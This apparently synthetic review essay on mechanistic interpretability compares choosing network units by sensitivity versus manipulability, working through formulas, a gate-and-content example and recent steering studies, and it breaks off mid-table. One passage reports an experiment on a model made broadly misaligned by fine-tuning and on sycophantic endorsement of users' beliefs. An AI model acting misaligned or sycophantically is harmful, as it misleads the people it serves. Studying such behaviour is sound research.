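# Sensitivity versus Manipulability: How to Choose Which Parts of a Neural Network to Intervene On

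## Units, interventions and the two criteria

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal parts. Researchers try to establish which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and many also want to change that behaviour by altering the parts while the network runs. These are separate tasks, because a part can have a large effect on the output and still be a poor way to control it. Adjusting such a part may push the output one way on some inputs and the opposite way on others.

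Anyone choosing which part of a network to intervene on can look for sensitivity or manipulability. Sensitivity is the size of a part's effect. Manipulability is how reliably setting the part produces a result chosen beforehand. A third criterion, stability under intervention, is whether the effect keeps its direction and rough size when conditions change. Sensitivity and manipulability are easy to confuse, partly because the same operations can measure either. Defining them exactly takes some vocabulary about how language models work.

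### From text to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and altering the parts of language models, describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions.

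For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector in a table, the embedding matrix. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. There is one such vector per token position. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update at one layer is:

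x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and x″ is what the next layer receives. Because the blocks only add to the stream, the vector that leaves the last layer is the sum of the embedding and every block's output. A researcher can use this sum to calculate how much each block contributed directly to a given token's score. A block also affects the score indirectly, by changing the input from which later blocks compute their own terms in the sum.

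Finally, the model multiplies the last vector by another matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Many experiments reduce the model's output to one quantity, the margin, which is the logit of a chosen output minus the logit of an alternative. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, study calculations in which a model writes a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse. Their margin is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. At a margin of 0 the two outputs are equally probable. At a margin of 2 the chosen output is about 7.4 times as probable as the alternative (e², since softmax exponentiates). The margin leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, so an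 intervention can raise it while the model writes something other than these two outputs.

### Units

A unit is any part of a network on which a researcher can intervene, and its activation is its value on a given input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) restricts the term to parts whose activation is a single number, which includes neurons, directions and sparse-autoencoder features but excludes attention heads. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey organised around the choice of unit, also includes heads and whole layers. The broader definition is more convenient for comparing experiments.

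The neuron is the smallest of these units. In a feed-forward block, each neuron has an input weight vector and an output weight vector. The model multiplies the residual stream by the input weights and passes the result through a non-linear function to get the neuron's activation. It then scales the output weights by that activation and adds them to the residual stream. A neuron always changes the residual stream along the same line, and its activation determines how far.

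An attention head is a larger unit. It compares the current position with earlier ones and computes a weight for each. It also computes a content vector from each position, and its output is the weighted sum of these vectors, passed through a final linear transformation. The weights come from a softmax, so they are never negative, but the content vectors can point in any direction.

A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of many neurons or of many coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them along nearly perpendicular directions. But directions are harder to search than neurons. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in an earlier version of their survey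 that anyone can list a network's neurons and try them one at a time, whereas finding a meaningful direction requires an outside tool, such as a classifier.

The sparse autoencoder is one such tool, a second network that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active components. An encoder maps the activation vector to a much longer list of numbers, typically 16 to 128 times as long according to Zhang and colleagues, and a decoder maps the list back. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the numbers in the list, and the second penalty drives most of them to zero. Each entry in the list has its own direction in the decoder, called a sparse-autoencoder feature, and the entry is that feature's activation on the current input. The rebuilt vector never matches the original perfectly, so replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction can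 change what the model does even when no feature has been altered.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers intervene on units in three main ways, each of which answers a different question.

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero or an average value to find out what the model loses. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers zeroed the neurons that respond selectively to Chinese. The model lost much of its ability to write Chinese and answered in English.

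Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with its value on another input to show what information the unit carries from one run to the other. In a well-known version, researchers ask a model where the Space Needle is and add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" is no longer the likely answer. They then restore activations from the run without noise, one place at a time. If restoring an activation makes "Seattle" likely again, that activation carried the relevant fact.

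Steering means adding a vector to the activations, or raising or lowering a unit, to push the output in a chosen direction. What matters in steering is what an intervention can bring about. For example, to get more cheerful replies, one can average the residual stream over cheerful texts, subtract the average over neutral ones, and add the difference, multiplied by a factor called the dose, while the model writes.

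*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives these operations a common notation and divides them into two kinds. Ablation and patching fix a unit at a particular value, written do(v = v′). Steering and scaling modify the unit's existing value, so a shift of the same size leaves the unit at different values on different inputs.

For interventions that fix a value, Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a unit V on a measured quantity m, such as the margin, given an input x:

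IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here, v is the unit's natural value and v′ is its replacement. The formula doesn't specify v′, and Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice strongly affects which units appear to matter. Setting v′ to zero, to an average over many inputs, or to the value from one contrasting input can pick out different units.

Each of these operations can be used for diagnosis or control. A researcher can zero the Chinese neurons to find out what they do, or to keep Chinese out of a product's replies. Zhang and colleagues observe that ablation, patching and scaling have similar mechanics in both uses but different objectives. The scoring distinguishes the two uses. A diagnostic study measures how much the output changed, and a control study measures whether it changed as the researcher intended.

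### Sensitivity, manipulability and decodability

Sensitivity is how much the output changes, in any direction, when a researcher perturbs a unit. A rise of 2 in the margin therefore shows the same sensitivity as a fall of 2. The perturbation can be an ablation or an infinitesimal change to the activation. For an infinitesimal change, the measure is the gradient, which is the rate at which the margin changes as the activation changes.

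Manipulability is how reliably setting a unit produces an output chosen in advance while the text stays coherent. Each part of this definition rules out cases that sensitivity allows. The researcher has to name the output before intervening, rather than count whatever happens as the effect. The effect has to hold across many contexts, where a context is the input plus any text generated so far. Requiring coherent text sets an upper limit on the dose. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) classifies steering results as under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered, and treats the outcome as dependent on both the dose and the prompt.

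The same paper points out that counting successes can mislead, because some prompts produce the desired output without any intervention. For example, a request to summarise an academic paper tends to get an answer in a formal, academic tone, so steering towards formality will appear to succeed whichever unit the researcher picks. A fair measure of manipulability must therefore use the unsteered output as its baseline.

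A third property, decodability, is often mistaken for one of the other two. A property of the input is decodable from a unit if a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can recover it. For example, a probe might be able to tell from the residual stream whether a sentence is in the past tense, even if no later layer uses that information. High probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property, as Zhang and colleagues state, so an intervention is needed to show that it does.

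*Representation Without Control* (2026) gives an example of such a test. It examines whether risk-taking in simulated bets is controlled by a direction that separates realised, closed outcomes from open ones that exist only on paper. If the direction governs risk-taking, steering towards one end should make the bets larger and steering towards the other should make them smaller. Neither a probe's accuracy nor a change in bets when the direction is disturbed is enough to show this.

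A study's goals determine which property it should measure. Mueller and colleagues set separate standards for explaining a behaviour and for editing or steering it. An explanation should be faithful to the model and understandable to people. An intervention for editing or steering should first perform well on its task, then work widely and disturb little else. Few methods serve both goals in practice. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers typically design a method for either understanding or control.

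### A gate and its content

A network with two units is enough to pull the criteria apart. Let the margin be

m = a · b

where a is a gate that is never negative and b carries content that can have either sign. In context 1, a = 1 and b = 2, so the margin is 2 and the model prefers the chosen output. In context 2, a = 1 and b = −2, so the margin is −2 and the model prefers the alternative.

The gradient of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the gradient for a is 2 in context 1 and −2 in context 2, and the gradient for b is 1 in both. A researcher who ranks units by mean absolute gradient gets 2 for a and 1 for b, and concludes that a is the more important unit, which is correct if importance means sensitivity.

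Suppose the researcher wants a positive margin in both contexts. Raising a increases the margin in context 1, where it was already positive, but lowers it further in context 2. The margin in context 2 is −2a and a cannot be negative, so changing a can at best produce a tie there, with the gate shut. Raising b increases the margin in both contexts. Raising it by more than 2 makes both margins positive, and lowering it by the same amount makes both negative. The table gives the margin after each intervention.

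| Intervention | Margin in context 1 | Margin in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 |
| Set a to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set b to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set a to its average over both contexts (1) | 2 | −2 |
| Set b to its average over both contexts (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Patch a from the other context | 2 | −2 |
| Patch b from the other context | −2 | 2 |
| Raise a by 1 | 4 | −4 |
| Raise b by 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Raise b by 3 | 5 | 1 |

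Zeroing either unit changes the margin by the same amount, so zero-ablation does not distinguish the gate, a, from the content, b. Replacing each unit with its average gives a different result. The gate already equals its average, so replacing it changes nothing, even though the margin still depends on a just as much. Patching also singles out b, because b is the only unit that differs between the contexts.

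How the researcher averages the gradients also matters. If the researcher keeps the signs, the gradients average 0 for a and 1 for b, which reverses the ranking. Zhang and colleagues list both kinds of average as ordinary practice.

Changing b has no effect in a context where the gate a is 0, but a researcher who tested only contexts 1 and 2 would not discover this. Now suppose the network contains another unit, c, that copies b but feeds into nothing. A probe can read the sign of the content from c perfectly, but the gradient at c is zero in every context, and no value of c changes the margin. So c is decodable but neither sensitive nor manipulable. The gate is not decodable, because it is 1 in both contexts 1 and 2 and a probe therefore cannot read the sign from it.

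Real transformers contain gates of this kind. An attention weight is never negative, and it multiplies content that may favour either output, so increasing a head's attention to an earlier word strengthens whatever that word contributes. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar contrast between layers. An "amplifier" pushes toward whichever sign the model is writing, like a in the example. A "stamp" pushes toward one fixed sign regardless of context, which makes it closer to b.

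### Putting size and direction in one formula

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, separate size from direction in a way that applies to a full vocabulary. They ask how much a small movement along a direction v, at a particular activation, increases the total probability of the tokens that express a concept. To a first approximation the answer is a product:

change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

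Here Jv is the change the movement produces in all the logits, and r is a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The symbols σ and corr mean standard deviation and correlation, both weighted by the model's current token probabilities.

The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the output reacts to the movement. It is a standard deviation, which is never negative, so it measures sensitivity. The middle factor, responsiveness, depends only on the context and is small when the concept's tokens have either almost no probability or nearly all of it. The last factor, alignment, is the only one that can be negative. It shows whether the movement favours or disfavours the concept's tokens.

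The gate example fits the formula exactly if the vocabulary has only two tokens. The chosen token has a probability of 0.88 in context 1 and 0.12 in context 2, and responsiveness is 0.32 in both. The capacity of a is 0.65 in both contexts, twice that of b. Its alignment is +1 in context 1 and −1 in context 2, so a small increase in a changes the probability at a rate of +0.21 in context 1 and −0.21 in context 2. For b, the alignment is +1 and the rate is +0.105 in both contexts. Ranking by capacity alone would put a first without showing that its effect changes sign between contexts.

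The formula describes only the effect of small movements on the chosen tokens at one point. A researcher still has to generate text to check whether it stays coherent at a larger dose. High capacity and positive alignment in one context therefore do not establish manipulability, which requires success across contexts at a usable dose.

### Several names for one contrast

The literature has no settled terms for this distinction. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, uses "leverage" for the ability of a dose or an attribution score to move the model's state, and "reach" for the coherent effect on behaviour that actually follows. Agarwal and colleagues use localization to mean naming the layers, heads or directions that carry a decision, and steerability to mean showing that an intervention there changes what the model does. Shafran and Geva discuss sensitivity and control.

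These pairs overlap but are not identical. Leverage includes changes to the model's internal state as well as to its output. Localization can rest on evidence other than sensitivity, such as each layer's direct contribution to the margin, which can be measured without perturbing the network.

*AnyEdit++* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge stored in language models, uses "controllability" for what this report calls sensitivity, although readers would expect the word to mean manipulability. The paper uses a gradient to measure how strongly the length of the model's final state vector responds to a small change at each layer and token position. This doesn't involve choosing a target output in advance or checking any generated text.

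## The case for choosing units by sensitivity

An intervention on a unit can change the output only if the output depends on that unit. Researchers who choose units by sensitivity start from this requirement, and add that they can measure or estimate the dependence for every unit. They object to a common alternative, steering units whose activations rise and fall with a behaviour.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple case in which the alternative fails. Two units always take the same value, and the output equals the second. Raising the first unit alone doesn't change the output, but a regression of the output on that unit has a slope of 1, which wrongly suggests that raising the unit by 1 would raise the output by 1. Running a network on ordinary text shows only how it responds to the combinations of activations that such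 text produces, and an intervention usually creates a new combination. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of functions, the same observations are compatible with an intervention effect of any size and either sign. A researcher with access to the network can determine the effect by computing gradients or by intervening.

### Measuring and estimating effects

The direct method is to ablate or patch one unit at a time and record the change in the margin. Each unit needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt, treating a neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for that one prompt.

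Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. If a unit's activation is v on the original input and v′ on the other input, then

estimated change in margin = (v′ − v) × ∂m/∂v

where ∂m/∂v is the gradient of the margin at the original activation. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the margin as a straight-line function of the activation. It estimates the indirect effect with the sign reversed. The method needs one forward pass on each input to obtain v and v′. It also needs one backward pass, which works back from the margin and computes its gradient with respect to every activation. Those three passes cover all the units for that pair of inputs.

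In the gate example, where the margin is a · b, patching b from context 2 into context 1 gives an estimated change of (−2 − 2) × 1 = −4. The exact change is also −4, because the margin is linear in b. The estimate for a is (1 − 1) × 2 = 0, even though a has the larger gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that a gradient finds the units that could most strongly cause an output, while attribution finds the units that did cause it, because they were both active and influential.

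Patching b in the other direction, from context 1 into context 2, gives +4, so the signed estimates average to zero. Kramár and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute values. Their score therefore measures only sensitivity, not which output the unit promotes.

The estimate is poor where the margin is far from a straight line. Suppose the margin rises one-for-one with a unit until the unit reaches 1, then stays flat. If the unit is at 3 on the original input and 0 on the other, patching lowers the margin by 1, but attribution patching estimates no effect because the gradient at 3 is zero. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys, the vectors from which an attention head computes its weights. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. A small error can also hide a large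 total effect when a unit's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. To disrupt this cancellation, AtP* repeats the estimate with the gradient through each layer blocked in turn.

Integrated gradients handle the flat region by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations:

contribution = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v on the path from v′ to v

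In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest. The average gradient is 1/3, and multiplying it by the difference of 3 gives 1, the unit's exact contribution. With ten evenly spaced points, the estimate is 0.9, because three of the ten fall where the gradient is 1. More points give a better estimate, but each requires at least one more pass through the model.

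### Steering the highest-ranked units

Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI tested attribution as a way to choose sparse-autoencoder features to steer. They first studied a model that misbehaved in many areas after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of completions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They estimated how much each feature had raised the log-probability of each completion, using the first-order formula with the average activation as the replacement. They kept the 100 features with the largest difference in this estimate between the misaligned and aligned completions. For comparison, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

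They steered with each feature in turn, suppressing it in the misaligned model or raising it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the completions. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the models away from or towards misalignment, and their average effect was larger. They found the same in a second case, where the model sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs and the researchers had 148 pairs of completions. One feature had the highest attribution in both cases and was also the strongest for steering towards both behaviours, increasing misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. Text steered with it was aggressive and incendiary, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

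The comparison changed the data being contrasted as well as the scoring method. The activation scores contrast two models, while the attribution scores contrast two completions from one model. Those completions contain the behaviour that the steering is meant to change, so some of attribution's advantage may come from better-targeted data. The attribution score also has a sign, so the top 100 were features that had pushed towards the misaligned answer. A sensitivity measure that ignored the sign would have ranked features that pushed equally hard the other way just as high.

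A study of attention heads has a cleaner design, because it applies the same steering methods to heads chosen in different ways. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, wanted to control properties that spread over a whole response, such as whether it is in verse. They wrote 50 pairs of prompts that ask the same question, one requesting prose and the other verse, and recorded the model's response to each. They then ran the model on the prose prompt, patched one head with its activation from the verse prompt, and computed

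score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

The formula does not subtract the unpatched difference, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that difference is the same for every head. The researchers steered the heads with the highest average scores. A second task was to make feedback less sycophantic, using pairs in which the user says they love or hate a haiku.

They compared this ranking with four others: attribution patching, the effect of zeroing each head, the accuracy of a probe trained on each head, and random choice. They tested each ranking with 12 fractions of the heads, from 1% to 100%, at 10 doses each. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended property, relevance and fluency. The table shows each ranking's success rate, averaged over all 120 combinations, when steering added the difference between the heads' mean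 activations on the two kinds of prompt.

| Model and task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Zeroing | Probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, verse | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-13B, verse | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR-10.7B, verse | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-14B, sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-13B, sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
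| SOLAR-10.7B, sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Attribution patching did about as well as exact patching with a small fraction of the computation. Across all models, steering methods and tasks, including a third task on refusals, both averaged 0.40, compared with 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for zeroing. Zeroing also measures a head's effect, so its poor result is a problem for a simple version of the case for sensitivity. Patching did better than zeroing, using a replacement value that carried the property the researchers wanted to produce.

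The advantage also depended on how the researchers steered. When they overwrote each head with a scaled average activation from the verse prompts, heads chosen by probes beat heads chosen by patching on Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) and SOLAR (0.33 against 0.13). For some targets, selecting heads hardly mattered. Steering a random 3% of heads could reach 100% success on the sycophancy task, and on some models and tasks steering all the heads worked as well as steering a selected few. These figures come from the same 50 prompts they used to rank the heads. On new datasets, success fell to between 10% and 30% for sycophancy and ranged from 20% to 80% for verse.

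Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to single neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They use an attribution method called RelP, which treats attention weights and other non-linear factors as constants during the backward pass. It therefore needs only one backward pass, while their integrated gradients used ten. They first tested RelP on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are" and not "is". When they left about 200 neurons intact and set the others to their averages, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed almost all of that preference.

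They then built 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they used attribution to select 257 neurons. They chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one they called "say a capital". They took the neuron with the highest attribution in that group and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most questions, changing this one neuron's activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

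This is better evidence of a consistent effect across contexts than a single example could provide. But the researchers chose the neuron for its description as well as its attribution, and switching from a capital to its state is narrow control. High attribution did not guarantee even that much control. On the Dallas question, steering the group of neurons that the researchers associated with the concept of a state did not change the top answer.

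### How far the estimate holds as the dose grows

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but steering is useful only at doses large enough to change what the model writes. Guo and colleagues measured how well attribution predicts the effect on the log-probability of the correct answer as the dose increases. They studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer, on eleven tasks, including recalling capitals and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on another 1,755.

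They compare attribution with two scores that use only observed activations and outputs. One is the probe coefficient, the slope from a regression of the output on the feature's activation at the last token. The other is FDFI, a published test of feature importance. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that FDFI ranks first for this task raises the probability to 0.353. Zeroing the feature it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403, although this changes the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient predicts both results closely. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and their evidence is the aggregate results.

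To test the smallest doses, they took 380 feature-task pairs, choosing the features with the largest probe coefficients, and moved each feature up and down by a quarter of a standard deviation. In all 380 pairs, attribution had the correct sign and was closer to the realised effect than the probe coefficient was. The median ratio of the realised effect to the effect predicted by attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model, while the probe coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. This is strong evidence against the probe coefficient but only weak evidence for attribution, because a gradient is bound to be accurate for small enough steps, and these steps changed the answer's probability by a median of only 0.02% to 0.09%.

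Guo and colleagues measure larger doses in multiples of the highest activation that the feature reached on the test prompts. They say the estimate has broken down if the realised effect differs from it by more than half its size. At a dose of one maximum activation, the estimate broke down for 4% to 24% of the pairs that FDFI had selected, depending on the model, and its sign was correct for about 95% to 98%. At five times that dose, it broke down for 65% to 74% of the FDFI pairs and 39% to 60% of the pairs selected by probe coefficient. Even at this higher dose, attribution was closer to the realised effect than the probe coefficient was for at least 95% of pairs.

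The model's answer also changed more often as the dose rose. For the FDFI-selected pairs, the first token of the top answer changed in 5% to 22% of cases at a dose of one maximum activation and in 30% to 68% at a dose of five. So attribution was least accurate at the doses that most often changed the answer.

Its value for choosing features declined in the same way. The next table shows how often, across 28 combinations of model and task, the feature ranked first by each score was the one with the largest steering effect per unit of dose. Random choice would pick that feature about 3.3 times.

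| Dose | Attribution | Probe coefficient | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 maximum activations | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 maximum activations | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Ablation also supported attribution. When the researchers zeroed one feature at a time, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probe reads only the last token, where many features never fire, so it predicts no change for them. The researchers also chose sets of up to ten features on some prompts and zeroed them on others. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 combinations, but the uncertainty across tasks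 is too wide to conclude that the average difference is real.

The researchers planned the small-dose and single-feature tests in advance, but they designed the tests at maximum activation and the comparison of sets after seeing their main results, so these last two deserve less confidence. All the tests measure the effect on the log-probability of one fixed answer. They show that attribution predicts sensitivity well at moderate doses but do not test manipulability. Guo and colleagues themselves say that the value of a larger ablation effect depends on what the intervention is for.

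### What the MIB benchmark asks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores methods for finding important components separately from methods for finding a particular variable. The first track, circuit localization, asks a method to rank a network's components or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked part, called the circuit, and replaces everything else with activations from a contrasting input. It then computes

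faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the margin with every component replaced. A circuit that preserves the full margin has a faithfulness of 1.

The benchmark repeats this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and plots faithfulness against size. The CPR score is the area under the curve and favours components that help the model perform the task. The CMD score is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. CMD favours components with any strong effect, including those that hurt performance, so it is closer to sensitivity.

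A form of integrated gradients did best on average. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Its CMD there was at most 0.04 on all four models tested, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of every connection did worse than the integrated-gradients estimate on Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49 against 0.03. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching takes so long to run that they had to use fewer examples. They also point out that measuring connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. Steering several units at once has the same problem, even when each unit is measured exactly.

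In the second track, causal variable localization, a method must find the features that hold a given variable, such as whether an addition carries a one. The model receives 17 + 25, but with those features set to the values they have for 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the features hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score on most tasks is the proportion of these predictions that are correct. This track comes much closer to measuring manipulability than the first, because the researcher specifies the output before intervening. However, it tests only short answers and activation values that occur naturally on another input. A task on facts about cities also measures selectivity, since the intervention should not change the answer in half of its tests.

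The best method in this track was distributed alignment search, which trains directions so that intervening on them produces the predicted outputs. Averaged across layers, it scored 95% for the answer variable in a multiple-choice task on Gemma-2, but only 31% for the carry variable, which was no better than chance. The methods tested here select or build features by training on the benchmark's own measure of success, without using attribution scores. The benchmark's support for attribution therefore comes from the circuit track, where methods look for the components that sustain a behaviour.

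### Sensitivity as a first screen

Apart from the circuit results, much of this evidence comes from studies that justify their choice of units by steering them. These include OpenAI's study, Generative Causal Mediation and the work on the capitals neuron. If successful steering is the test of a good choice, then it is the real criterion, and sensitivity is only a way to predict it. A researcher who could steer every unit and grade the results would not need attribution scores.

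But steering every unit to test it is not feasible at scale. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically work with a dictionary of two million features, and steering each one means generating and grading many completions. They used attribution to reduce the candidates to 100. To find units with large effects, Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend taking units in descending order of estimated effect and checking each by exact patching. On this view, sensitivity is a first screen that takes little compute, and the final choice is based on a test that takes more.

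This kind of screen can tolerate false positives. Some highly sensitive units in trained models fail to steer, but the second test will remove them with some extra computing time. False negatives are more serious because the researcher never tests them. As a partial safeguard, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the rejected units and using the results to bound the size of any missed effect.

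That safeguard doesn't cover units that were inactive on the chosen inputs. If a unit has the same activation on both inputs, its attribution and its exact patching effect are both zero, even if raising it would steer the model strongly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore prefer gradients for finding features that can steer towards a given completion, and attribution for finding what caused the completion. A screen for steering could also rank units by gradient, but it would then admit units like the gate, whose effect reverses between contexts.

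## The case for choosing units by manipulability

A researcher who wants a particular output can intervene on each candidate unit and keep those that produce it. Screening by sensitivity first saves computation, but it can exclude less sensitive units that would have produced the output. The case for manipulability is that researchers should consider the intended output from the start when they select units.

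### Perfect control

Control theory has a formal version of this goal. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, set out a definition that they credit to Touchette and Lloyd. Suppose an experimenter can set a variable X, can observe a background variable Z, and wants to determine an outcome Y. X perfectly controls Y at a given value of Z if:

- Y is then a function of X, so that each setting of X leads to exactly one outcome; and
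- every possible outcome of Y follows from some setting of X.

For a language model, X is the value of a unit, Z is the context and Y is the output. In the gate example, the content unit b meets both conditions if Y is whichever output has the higher logit. The gate a does not, because no setting of it gives the alternative the higher logit in context 1. Neither condition depends on the size of the effect on the margin, so a small effect is enough if it decides the output. An effect that always favours the same output is not enough, however large it is.

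Real models rarely meet this standard. Random sampling of tokens breaks the first condition, and a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens makes the second unrealistic. Janzing and colleagues therefore suggest a measure of how close X comes to perfect control. When X and Z are independent, it is

degree of control = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. H(Y | Z) is large when different settings of X produce many different outcomes. H(Y | X, Z) is the uncertainty left after the experimenter sets X. If X fully determines which of two equally common outcomes occurs, the degree of control is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

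A high value on this measure doesn't guarantee that one setting works in every context. Let X, Y and Z each be 0 or 1, let a fair coin decide Z, and let Y be 1 whenever X and Z differ. X controls Y perfectly at each value of Z, and the degree of control is one bit if X is also a coin flip. But an experimenter who sets X to 1 without looking at Z gets Y = 1 only half the time. Janzing and colleagues use this case to criticise measures that average over Z, which are zero here even though X affects Y. For steering, though, the average is often the relevant quantity, because researchers usually apply the same vector at the same dose to every prompt.

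### Deriving the change in a concept's probability

Perfect control is a standard for judging units, not a method for finding them. Shafran and Geva's product of capacity, responsiveness and alignment is more useful for finding units because it predicts how a small movement will affect a chosen concept. Its derivation takes four steps.

Let h be the activation at some layer and v the direction in which the researcher moves it. Let z be the logits and p the next-token probabilities, each with one entry per token. As before, r has a 1 for each of the concept's tokens and a 0 for every other token, so the concept's total probability is the sum of rᵢpᵢ over all tokens i.

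A small movement v changes the logits by approximately

Δz ≈ Jv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of the rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of h. Jv is therefore a list with one number per token.

The softmax then turns changes in logits into changes in probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

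Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ × ((Jv)ᵢ − mean of Jv)

The mean weights each token by its current probability. Adding up these changes over the concept's tokens gives

change in concept probability ≈ mean of (r × Jv) − (mean of r) × (mean of Jv)

The right-hand side is the definition of a covariance, written Cov_p(r, Jv), where the subscript p is a reminder that the means use the probabilities as weights. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

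Cov_p(r, Jv) = σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv)

These are capacity, responsiveness and alignment, in that order. Because r contains only ones and zeros, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. It peaks at 0.5 when q is 0.5 and falls to about 0.1 when q is 0.01.

Only capacity measures sensitivity. It does not depend on the list r, so its value is the same whichever concept the researcher has in mind. Shafran and Geva show that capacity also determines the overall size of the change in the output. For a movement αv, where α is the dose, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) is approximately α²/2 times the square of the capacity. They tested this with 64 random directions at 14 doses, and the predicted divergence closely matched the observed one.

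### Equal sensitivity, different outcomes

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the target is the first token, so r = (1, 0, 0). Direction A changes the logits by (1, −1, −1) and direction B changes them by (0, √2, −√2).

The weighted mean change is 0 for both directions. The variance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1 for A and 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1 for B. Both therefore have a standard deviation of 1, and sensitivity would rank them equally. The table adds a third case, in which the researcher moves backwards along A.

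| Direction | Change in logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Rate of change of target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
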